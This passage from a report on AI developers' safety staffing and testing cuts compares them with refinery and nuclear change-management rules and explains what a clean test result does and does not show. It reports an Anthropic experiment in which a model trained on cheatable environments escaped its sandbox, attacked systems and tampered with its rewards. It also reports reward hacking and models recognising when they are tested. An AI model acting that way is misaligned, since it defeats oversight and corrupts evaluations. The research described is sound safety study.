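Anthropic's August post also mentions about 150 product engineers who moved to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of a temporary effort that began in April, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them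 by early summer. Many of the 150 may therefore have returned to their products before Anthropic discovered the break-ins.

The earliest break-in happened in the same month this effort started. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic wrote, especially those run by third parties. This doesn't mean the engineers achieved nothing, since they were defending Anthropic's own systems and the incidents took place in someone else's. But anyone who judged Anthropic's safety that spring by the number of people working on it would have seen a large improvement and missed the gap in evaluations.

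A second move came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents the company's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he wants Congress to pass.

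*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in August and moved resources towards safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. OpenAI also said that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring would account for a sixth of the new total if it covered everything OpenAI runs, or an eleventh if it covered half.

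### What the numbers leave out

The companies supplied all these figures, which measure the resources put into safety work. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of people who worked on security before the 150 arrived, and Mathur gives no starting total for the November move. As with Meta's job cuts, the relative size of both moves is therefore unclear.

A bigger safety team can still fall behind if its work grows faster than its staff. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If 100 people joined a safety staff of 200 while the work doubled, each person would have a third more to do than before. Safety work need not grow in step with the models' abilities, and AI tools may speed up the safety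 staff too. Delaying the next model also helps, because it slows the growth of the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

Anthropic had already run into this problem with the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, known as *environments*. A badly built environment may reward a model for cheating. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers and software could check them. Nobody had cut the reviewing, but it had shrunk relative to the number of environments. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. It returned those to use only after fixing them.

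Anthropic then tested what happens without such checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations where another AI model supplied the results of every action, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

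This experiment is much better evidence for the value of safety work than a count of engineers, because it links the work to a result. But it exaggerates the effect of an ordinary cut, because the model was trained on environments known to be bad, while a company that lost a third of its reviewers would still train mostly on sound ones. Anthropic could estimate how much a smaller review team would let through by repeating the experiment with 5%, 10% and 20% bad environments in the mix.

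### Who disclosed what

| Change | Where the main account came from | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, 2024 | OpenAI | How much computing power the team had received |
| OpenAI shortens tests, 2025 | Eight people who spoke to the Financial Times | Hours of testing before and after |
| Meta cuts risk reviewers, 2025 | A memo and insiders, through the press | How many reviewers remained |
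| X cuts safety staff, 2022–23 | X, under an order from eSafety | The effect on safety |
| Anthropic omits expert biology sessions for Opus 5, 2026 | Anthropic | The full evidence behind the choice |
| Anthropic halts external cyber tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Dates and tests lost |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety and security, 2026 | Anthropic | Starting totals |

The companies announced the increases themselves, while much of what is known about the cuts came from employees, reporters or a regulator. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* cites a New Yorker profile, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, that described OpenAI as closing safety teams and allegedly scaling back safety measures. Disputes over cuts also tend to end without figures. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports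 that ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still took most of the company's computing power and investment. That dispute concerned research in general, but the later one over the Preparedness team was similar.

These cases don't establish a general rule. OpenAI announced the end of Superalignment, and Anthropic published both of its 2026 reductions, so some of the difference may be due to the companies themselves. The cases are also a biased sample, because employees who dislike a cut have a reason to tell a reporter, while few people leak news that their team has grown. Cuts that nobody noticed and increases that nobody announced are missing. A regulator could test whether the pattern holds by asking several developers eSafety's staffing questions and comparing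 their answers with what each had announced.

Announcements of increases still need checking. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's remark about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date for the delayed training or will see the day it begins. It points to a better source, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month there, and a false statement in that document carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay.

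### Stopping first and assessing afterwards

Of the six parts of an evaluated decision, Anthropic handled reversal best. It restarted the tests and published the conditions for doing so. It also described new monitoring of the tests, but not how it would track the effects of having stopped them. For independent challenge, it planned a METR review of the incidents, but not of the halt. The post contains no baseline of planned tests, no assessment of what would be lost by stopping them, and no name of the person who approved the halt. Anthropic may have some of this on file, but on the published record, the halt was an explicit decision made for good reasons and incompletely assessed.

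Some of those gaps were unavoidable at the start. A rule that required a written assessment before every reduction would have forced Anthropic either to break the rule or to keep running tests that might attack somebody. Any requirement to evaluate cuts therefore has to let a company stop a dangerous test immediately. The person who stops it could record the reason and the affected models within a day or two, and the company could assess the lost testing within a few weeks. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can do a full assessment first.

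A company could abuse an exception like this by calling an inconvenient test dangerous and never resuming it. The permission to stop should therefore expire unless the company justifies an extension to someone independent. The company should also have to hold back any model whose tests it has stopped, or show what evidence replaced them. Otherwise it could stop outside testing on safety grounds and still sell a model whose hacking skills no outsider had checked.

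## How refineries and nuclear sites treat cuts that may affect safety

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol when a tower and the drum connected to it overfilled. The drum vented directly into the air, so nearly a tanker load of petrol fell to the ground in less than two minutes and then ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation". It called for a requirement that companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts affect safety. By March 2025 the United States had still not added this requirement to its federal safety standard, but UK nuclear operators already work under a similar rule.

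### The cuts at Texas City

Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chairman, described the cuts to Congress in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007). Shortly after BP acquired Amoco and its Texas City refinery in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs across the company. The same percentage applied regardless of how dangerous each site was, and Texas City was old and in poor condition. Budget pressure there led managers to cut nearly 75% of training posts. Operators' training was inadequate, particularly for abnormal situations.

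The effect of a staffing cut can grow without further job losses, as it did in the control room. Two operators had watched the unit that later exploded and the one next to it. In 1999 BP removed one of them to save money, and in 2001 it gave the remaining operator a third unit. The number of units per operator therefore rose from one to two and then to three.

Spending at BP's Texas City refinery rose between 2000 and 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergency needs, while chronic equipment problems remained. Total spending would therefore have been a poor guide to the plant's safety. In 2004, executives challenged BP's refineries to cut another 25% from the following year's budgets, and the refineries made part of that cut. Safety audits had already shown that too little investment was putting Texas City at risk of a major accident, and at least one of BP's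 executive directors had seen this evidence. But BP apparently had no procedure that made executives respond to the audits before they set the budget.

The cuts were one of several causes of the explosion. Merritt said poor training, thin staffing and fatigue contributed to it. Cost had also discouraged managers from replacing the drum with a flare, which burns off escaping gas and would have prevented the accident or made it much smaller. But six important alarms, instruments and controls were faulty that day, and BP had placed occupied work trailers too close to the unit. All the deaths occurred in or around those trailers. BP agreed that the accident was preventable and said its own investigation had broadly similar findings. It also said it did not understand the basis for some of the CSB's preliminary comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP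 plant blast*.

### Fewer injuries, greater danger

BP measured safety in these years mainly by personal injuries, chiefly from slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents, and it made progress in reducing them. According to the CSB's preliminary findings, reported in CBS News' *Report Chides BP Over Fatal Fire* (2006), many of BP's safety initiatives had focused on injury rates and on following procedures while catastrophic risks remained.

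Everyday injuries and major accidents have different causes. A slippery staircase hurts somebody fairly often, so a manager who fixes it soon sees the injury rate fall. A faulty gauge on a distillation tower may hurt nobody for years and then contribute to the deaths of a dozen people. Safety, measured only by the injury rate, counted for just 10% in managers' pay plans. Managers increased bonuses at Texas City for a year in which three workers had died.

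BP had better measures available, which could have served as leading indicators and did not depend on anyone getting hurt. Most start-ups of the tower between 2000 and 2005 had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, but BP did not investigate them as near misses. The refinery had also completed only 33% of the actions it had set itself after process safety incidents (those involving the plant's hazardous materials).

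BP had also weakened the group most likely to press for such measures. After its mergers, it spread its process safety staff across the company, which saved money, and they no longer reported to senior refinery executives. The refinery had five managers between 2001 and 2003, and they changed too often to follow a slow deterioration. Merritt pointed out that a manager could collect the reward for meeting a cost target and leave before the consequences appeared.

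### The recommendation to OSHA

Refineries already had to follow a federal standard on process safety, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It required a management of change review for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The CSB asked OSHA in March 2007 to extend this requirement explicitly to three further kinds of change that may affect process safety:

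- major organisational changes such as mergers, acquisitions and reorganisations
- personnel changes, including changes in staffing levels or experience
- policy changes such as budget cuts

Many companies were not doing this voluntarily. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) cites a 2002 survey, from three years before the explosion, in which only 44% of chemical processing companies assessed organisational change in their MoC programmes. The figure does not measure how well those companies assessed such changes or whether doing so made them safer.

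OSHA answered that its standard already covered the changes on the CSB's list when they affected chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. On that reading, a refinery that removed an operator and rewrote the start-up procedure for one person would need a review. A refinery that dismissed three-quarters of its trainers but left every procedure unchanged might not need one. Yet losing the trainers could do more damage, because operators might no longer know how to follow the procedures.

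OSHA explained its position in a memorandum to its regional administrators instead of amending the standard. Its director of enforcement programmes wrote the memorandum, *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009). The CSB objected that a memorandum is much less permanent than a rule, and feared that a company could defeat the interpretation in court by arguing that the standard had not given fair warning of what it required. OSHA's own notice above the memorandum partly supports that argument, since it says that interpretation letters cannot create additional obligations for employers.

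In July 2013 the CSB classified OSHA's response to the recommendation as unacceptable, along with its responses to six others. Members of the public at the meeting pointed to the political and rulemaking obstacles facing OSHA, according to Safety+Health. OSHA later considered a revision, and the CSB thanked it for this in a statement carried by ISHN's *CSB chemical safety facility improvement is in slow mo*. But by the explosion's twentieth anniversary in March 2025, this was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2025). The blog criticised the CSB for publishing an anniversary report without OSHA's side of the story.

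### Licence Condition 36

Britain's nuclear industry, part of the sector David Robinson wanted AI developers to learn from, has the explicit duty that American refineries lack under federal rules. A company needs a licence to operate a nuclear site, and the licence comes with numbered conditions. Licence Condition 36 concerns the organisation itself. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, gives its six clauses, which in plain words are:

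1. The operator must provide and maintain enough money and staff to run the site safely.
2. It must have adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and must follow them.
3. It must submit any part of those arrangements to ONR for approval if ONR asks.
4. It must not alter an approved part without ONR's approval.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their importance for safety. They must also require documents that justify the safety of each proposed change, which go to ONR where appropriate.
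6. If ONR directs the operator to halt a change, the operator must stop and may not resume without ONR's consent.

The first clause also covers gradual decline, so an operator can breach the condition without deciding to cut anything. ONR's inspectors look for indirect signs of trouble, such as vacancies that stay open, delayed maintenance and unfunded safety improvements, but they don't normally audit an operator's finances. They can also trace a decision back to the company's headquarters, because the condition covers the whole company and not only the site.

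Under the fifth clause, a manager who wants a change has to justify its safety in writing. In a company without such a rule, the people who object to a cut usually have to show that it is dangerous, which may be difficult if the manager has the staffing figures and they don't.

*Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) states that only Britain's nuclear industry had a strict legal framework for organisational change. Chemical sites and offshore platforms had general safety duties and guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, and they had to revise their safety documents after significant changes. The paper slightly overstates the difference between nuclear and other industries, because it also describes a compulsory risk assessment for significant organisational changes on the railways. A railway company that considered a change insignificant had to record why.

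### From baseline to review

For example, a nuclear site might have ten engineers who check proposed modifications to the plant. Their manager wants to keep six, because new software will do part of the work.

The manager starts with the site's baseline. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, says the baseline should describe a fully capable organisation, not just the minimum for safe operation. If the baseline requires eight of these engineers, the plan would leave the site two short, and the manager has to show that the work now needs fewer people. The baseline also records weak points that a headcount would not show. In one of the guide's examples, an organisation has four people for a single policy post, while its only safety manager is about to retire and nobody has arranged a successor.

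The operator next screens the change, making a quick written judgement of whether it could affect nuclear safety. ONR expects operators to assume that every post and every change may affect safety until they can demonstrate otherwise. This includes posts in finance, procurement and human resources, since a late purchase order can leave a plant without a part it needs. After screening, replacing one qualified person with another usually needs no MoC case, and neither does a short absence.

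The change then receives a category based on the harm it could do, with no credit for planned precautions. Otherwise a promise of extra training would be enough to win a lower category and less scrutiny, whether or not the training ever happened. Operators may design their own scales, but ONR's guide gives this illustration:

| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety | Examples | What ONR expects |
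|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on and off the site | Sale or merger of the operator; large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of an important safety function | The change waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant, across much or all of a site | A significant cut to a safety team; a change to shift patterns | At least 20 working days' written notice, during which ONR can decide to review the change |
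| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | A small cut to a team; a transfer of duties between departments | An entry in a register that inspectors sample |
| 4 | Negligible or none | A cut to a team with little or no safety role; staff leaving after a project ends | An entry in the same register |

Losing four of ten engineers who check modifications is a significant cut to a safety team, so it falls in Category 2. If the case were borderline, ONR would expect the operator to choose the higher category. ONR also wants the operator to tell it about planned redundancies before the legal consultation period with staff begins.

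The detailed assessment would need to cover workload. If the ten engineers check 120 modifications a year, each handles 12. Six engineers would have to handle 20 each, two-thirds more, unless the software does reduce the work. ONR advises operators to consult the people affected, who often know things about their jobs that nobody has written down. Some operators also borrow a method from plant design, in which an independent chair leads a group through a list of keywords and asks what could go wrong under each.

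A qualified person other than the proposer first has to check the change's category. Most operators would then send a change like this one to a committee. ONR's guide provides for advice from the site's Nuclear Safety Committee or an equivalent body on major and significant changes. In the industry guide's example, a director or the chair of the relevant committee approves a significant change, while a line manager can approve a negligible one.

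Even after approval, the operator must complete the *enabling actions* identified in the assessment before the corresponding part of the change goes ahead. Here the software would have to pass its trials, and the six remaining engineers would have to learn the specialities of the four who are leaving. The operator can also use *shadow working*, in which the six would do the whole job for a month while the other four were still available, so that any modification they handled badly would show up while the plan could still be changed. It may also add hold points, letting two engineers leave first and the other two only if the work is still up to date.

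During the change, the operator watches leading indicators, perhaps overtime and the queue of modifications waiting for a check. If four people are due to leave and the queue doubles after the first two go, the other two stay. Afterwards, the operator reviews whether it made the change as planned and whether the change achieved its aims. If the money saved on four salaries went to overtime, the cut would fail that review even if safety had not suffered. The operator then updates the baseline so that the next proposal starts from the current organisation.

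The table simplifies ONR's power to intervene. The operator writes the requirement to wait for ONR's agreement into its own arrangements, and ONR describes such "derived powers" as administrative agreements with no formal legal basis. An operator that proceeded without that agreement would still risk breaching the second clause, which requires it to follow its arrangements. ONR's power to halt a change under the sixth clause is legally binding, but ONR expects to use it rarely.

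The procedure also allows for changes that cannot be approved in advance. According to the industry guide, someone who resigns at short notice may leave before anyone can approve the change. The operator can still assess what it has lost, arrange cover and decide whether to refill the post.

### One large cut or many small ones

The categories create an incentive to split a large cut into smaller ones, or "salami slicing". A manager who wants to reduce a team of ten engineers to six could propose one departure every six months. Each would look like a small reduction, which belongs in Category 3 and needs no notice to ONR. The team would shrink by 40% without anyone having assessed a cut of that size.

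Under ONR's guide, operators must not split a change that would belong in Category 1 or 2 as a whole into smaller changes in lower categories. Inspectors check the register for linked changes that the operator should have managed together.

The rule allows an operator to make a large change in stages, which may well be safer than making it all at once. The operator writes an overarching proposal that describes the whole change, its combined risk and the order of the stages. Each stage also needs its own detailed proposal and category. The overarching proposal cannot authorise any departures, so managers can't use it to approve every stage at once.

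Splitting can also happen without any intention to avoid scrutiny. One manager might cut maintenance planners because the central engineering office can do their work, while the head of that office cuts staff because the plants have their own planners. Each assessment could be reasonable if the other team stayed the same. ONR warns of this risk even within a single planned change, when different people lead its parts. The overarching proposal is supposed to identify this risk by covering the interfaces between the parts.

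The rule's weakness is that somebody has to recognise that several small changes belong together. ONR's guide gives no percentage or number of months after which they count as one. An operator could set its own limit by categorising each cut by the total posts a safety team has lost in the past two years. The second departure from the ten-person team would then count as a 20% cut and the fourth as 40%, whatever the reason for each. This would lead to some unnecessary assessments, especially in small teams, where one retirement is a large percentage of the staff.

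### Evidence that the rules work

Most of the evidence for rules like these comes from accidents that followed badly managed changes. Tait and Whitehead describe several:

- Longford, Australia, 1998: Esso had moved experienced engineers away from a gas plant to save money and redefined supervisors' roles, without adequate risk assessment. A fire and explosions killed two people and halted the natural gas supply for two weeks.
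- Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: a uranium processing company had reorganised a year earlier under commercial pressure. Workloads rose, and a crew that had lost its most experienced member bypassed safety procedures. Three workers suffered acute radiation syndrome.
- Afghanistan, 2006: a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A later review traced part of the cause to years of budget cuts and reorganisation that had blurred responsibility for safety.

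These cases show convincingly how an unassessed change can contribute to a disaster. They don't show how often that happens, because the paper includes only accidents, not unassessed changes that ended well. None happened at a British nuclear site, where Licence Condition 36 applies, so they provide little evidence of what the condition achieves. Tokaimura does show that being in the nuclear industry doesn't by itself prevent such accidents.

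The CSB similarly believed that good MoC programmes could have helped to prevent two older accidents, at an Equilon refinery and a CONDEA Vista plant, or to limit the damage, according to EHS Today's *CSB Bulletin Says 'Managing Change' Is Essential to Safety*. The CSB made this judgement in hindsight, and neither accident involved staffing cuts.

Texas City is the best evidence of how such rules fail. BP's own policy required an MoC review before anyone placed a trailer in the refinery, but most of the portable trailers near the unit never had one. BP did review the double-wide trailer where twelve people died, but nobody completed the actions the review had called for, and the unit's superintendent never gave the final approval that BP's procedures required.

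Inspectors could have noticed, but OSHA had never done a comprehensive, planned process safety inspection at the refinery before the explosion. It made only nine such inspections nationwide between 1995 and 2005, none at a refinery. In the twenty years before the disaster, ten workers died at Texas City, and OSHA collected $77,860 in net fines there. Britain's HSE, which oversaw a much smaller industry, had 105 specialist inspectors at the time of Merritt's testimony and examined each major site thoroughly every five years.

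Merritt told Congress that following and enforcing the existing rules would probably have prevented the accident. That is a serious objection to her own agency's recommendation, since a company that ignored its reviews of trailers might also have ignored reviews of job cuts. But even with better enforcement, an inspector who found that BP had cut most of its trainers would have had no explicit requirement to cite. The two measures therefore depend on each other, though the evidence from Texas City is stronger for enforcement.

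For Licence Condition 36, the guides describe in detail what inspectors should check, from the register of changes to whether the workforce understands the arrangements, but they give no figures on how often inspectors find problems. ONR is expected to halt changes only rarely, but halts could be rare because operators assess their changes well, because early talks with ONR resolve most problems, or because ONR is reluctant to interfere. The number of proposals that operators altered or withdrew after a challenge would help distinguish between these explanations.

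The industry supports the procedure. Its guide says good control of baselines and organisational change has been fundamental to coping smoothly with mergers, shrinking workforces and skills shortages. The industry has used the system for years, so its opinion deserves some weight. But it also has to satisfy ONR, which helped develop the guide, and the guide doesn't compare these sites with ones that lack such a procedure.

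Researchers could compare overtime and overdue maintenance at British nuclear sites and chemical plants a year after similar staffing cuts. California has its own rule on organisational change at refineries, so researchers could also compare its refineries with those in other states. Both studies would be more informative than another list of disasters, but neither would be conclusive, because nuclear sites differ from chemical plants in many other ways and California may inspect its refineries more often.

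American industry has also improved without the amendment. In its anniversary report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board credits companies with new standards on worker fatigue and safety indicators, better placement of trailers and more attention to organisational culture. Some of these changes address the same weaknesses as the amendment would. If most refineries now routinely assess staffing cuts, an explicit duty would mainly affect the companies that don't. Repeating the 2002 survey would show how many companies still don't.

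### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback is the staff time required. Large sites make many minor changes, and according to the industry guide, letting these bypass a committee removes a large burden. In an invented example, a site makes 200 changes a year, of which 180 take four hours of paperwork each, 18 take 40 hours each and two take 400 hours each. The total is 2,240 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. If every change took 40 hours, the total would be 8,000 hours, or nearly five jobs. Some of the people doing this work would probably be safety staff, whose numbers the procedure is meant to protect.

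Delay is a drawback as well. Twenty working days is about a month, and preparing the proposal takes longer. If the change would improve safety, the site has to keep the old arrangement in the meantime. Waiting is also hard on staff who know they may lose their jobs. The industry guide warns that long transitions can damage morale and that too many changes cause fatigue, though it also criticises managers who set unrealistic deadlines. Managers can't easily avoid the problem by keeping the plan secret, because then they can't consult the people who understand the work.

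ONR allows simpler procedures where the danger is lower. A site with little radioactive material can use a shorter process, and a company still building its first plant gets more flexibility because its organisation changes quickly. Both still have to assess the risks of their changes.

The drawback of the procedure that most worries people in the industry is that it can become paperwork that protects nobody. Tait and Whitehead warn that managers under financial pressure may come to see it as an obstacle and treat it as box-ticking, which leads to shortcuts and split-up changes. The industry guide similarly says that compliance systems added on top of normal work encourage people to care about appearances. An operator can look for this by comparing its old assessments with what happened afterwards. If almost none of the problems that later appeared were in the assessments, the people who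 wrote them were probably just filling in the form.

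## Whether the absence of problems shows that a cut cost nothing

A company that cuts safety testing without assessing the effect may later argue that it lost no safety capability, because its models came out on time and passed the remaining tests, and nothing serious went wrong. A critic who predicted trouble and saw none should become a little less worried. How much less depends on how likely the same results would have been if the cut had done damage.

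### Who has made the claim

No leading AI developer appears to have publicly made this whole argument about tests of its models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, but such a balance can include some loss. In a statement to ETV Bharat about the Preparedness team, OpenAI listed the research leaders still in place but didn't compare what the specialists had found before and after the change.

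Meta came closest, though in content moderation. In January 2025 it announced that it would enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram less aggressively. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and relied more on user reports for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of violating content, estimated from labelled samples, "remained largely unchanged for most problem areas".

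This is a better argument than most, because Meta measured the same thing before and after and reported two exceptions. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the second rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes. So even the clearest published version of the claim includes a small increase in harmful content.

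### What "none found" means

Suppose a model has a serious fault that testers find once per 100 hours of work on average. If every hour offers the same small chance of finding it, the probability of finding it at least once in T hours is

1 − exp(−T/100)

This gives a 99.8% chance of catching the fault in 600 hours of testing and a 45% chance in 60 hours. After such a cut, the testers are more likely than not to miss the fault, and when they do, they write "none found", just as they would for a sound model.

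A clean test is much weaker evidence after 60 hours than after 600. Suppose that before any testing there was a 20% chance that the model had the fault. The chance that the fault exists and escapes 60 hours of testing is 0.2 × 0.549, or about 0.11, and the chance that there is no fault is 0.8. The probability of a fault after a clean 60-hour test is therefore 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.8), or about 12%. After a clean 600-hour test, it is about 0.06%.

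The size of the loss depends on how hard the fault is to find:

| Average time to find the fault | Chance of finding it in 600 hours | Chance of finding it in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| 100 hours | 99.8% | 45% |
| 1,000 hours | 45% | 6% |

If all of a model's serious faults were of the first kind, the cut really would cost almost nothing.

The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, which real testing may not have. Testers usually try the obvious things first, so the later hours may be less productive. But they may also get better at finding faults as they learn the model's weaknesses, which would fit the report that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The formula also assumes that testers recognise a fault when they see it.

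Automation can make each hour of testing more productive. If it made each hour ten times as productive, 60 hours would accomplish as much as 600 did before. OpenAI's argument about efficiency depends on such a gain, which a developer can measure directly, without waiting for accidents.

### Ten releases without an incident

Incidents after release also provide evidence, but only a little. Suppose each release has the same probability *p* of causing a serious incident that becomes known, and that the releases are independent. The probability of ten releases without an incident is then (1 − *p*)^10. This equals 5% when *p* is about 26%, so 26% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per release. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 releases without an incident, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

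The claim that the cut did no harm also requires a comparison with the period before it. Suppose the cut doubled the risk of a problem from 5% to 10% per release. Ten releases in a row would be free of problems 60% of the time at the old risk and 35% of the time at the new one. Ten clean releases are therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the risk stayed the same as if it doubled, which is only weak evidence for the company's claim.

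The number of releases needed in each period to detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

A two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 430 releases before the cut and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. At one release a month, each period would last almost 36 years.

Real releases are even less informative than this, because successive models share data and methods and so aren't independent. Some incidents are also discovered late, as the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins was.

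Changes are easier to detect in common events, which is why X's response times could show one within months. A developer could use counts of near misses in the same way, provided they are related to the danger it wants to prevent, unlike the injury rates BP relied on.

### When the cut changes the measurement

A cut to safety staff can also remove some of the people who would have noticed the damage. Suppose 20 serious faults arise each year and a full team finds 18 of them. After a cut, the smaller team finds 9. The company's count of known faults has halved, and anyone who sees only that count will think the models have improved.

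Meta's later reports show how much a measurement can depend on the people making it. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more adult nudity and violent content on both platforms, and more bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and procedures, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If better training can raise the figure by about half, worse training could presumably lower it and make the platform seem to have become cleaner.

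The figures for violent content on Facebook are now very hard to interpret. Prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025 and 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter, then fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, still more than twice the first figure. But the labelling changed during this period, so the series can't show how much of the increase came from weaker enforcement. Meta also said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Having people and the tools label the same samples for one period would show how far the new method shifts the results.

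A company can also choose a measure that a cut can't make worse. Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook were correct, but that figure doesn't count the violating posts it left up. If a platform goes from 100 removals with 10 wrong to 50 with 5 wrong, its accuracy stays at 90% and its wrongful removals halve, however many violating posts remain. Social Media Today argued that Meta was letting through content its systems could detect and presenting this as a benefit to users.

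### Small tests and rare behaviour

Even a full set of tests covers far fewer responses than a model will eventually give users. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of producing one. A million responses to users would include about ten.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A question that produces no harmful answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing one later. They estimated each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, either by asking a model the question many times or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger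 set of questions.

The predictions were fairly good. The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests on the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

One result supports the case for smaller tests. When Jones and colleagues predicted how often a question would exceed a danger threshold, cutting the test from 1,000 questions to 100 raised the typical error only from a factor of about six to about seven. The forecast lost little accuracy because the method used near misses as well as failures. A report that gives only "none found" leaves out the near misses.

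The method has limits. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, far short of the billions of queries that models handle. The researchers also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but a determined attacker would adapt to the model.

Persistence matters as well as the number of questions. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to break 30 deliberately protected AI systems. Single attempts succeeded 1.97% of the time, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. On the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts worked. At that rate, if attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one success, and 3,000 would have about a 59% chance. But more effort doesn't always reveal much more, as METR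 found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Models that recognise tests

A passed test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

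The scores depend partly on the method. The best questions for one model could work badly on another, and all the models judged records produced by some Claude models to be more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems. They measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether models act on that recognition.

Testers who count only unprompted remarks can easily conclude that models are becoming less aware of being tested when they are becoming more aware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model said unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

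It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In an experiment described in the same paper, researchers artificially altered models' awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The ability to tell tests from real use seems widespread, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in all six open models it examined.

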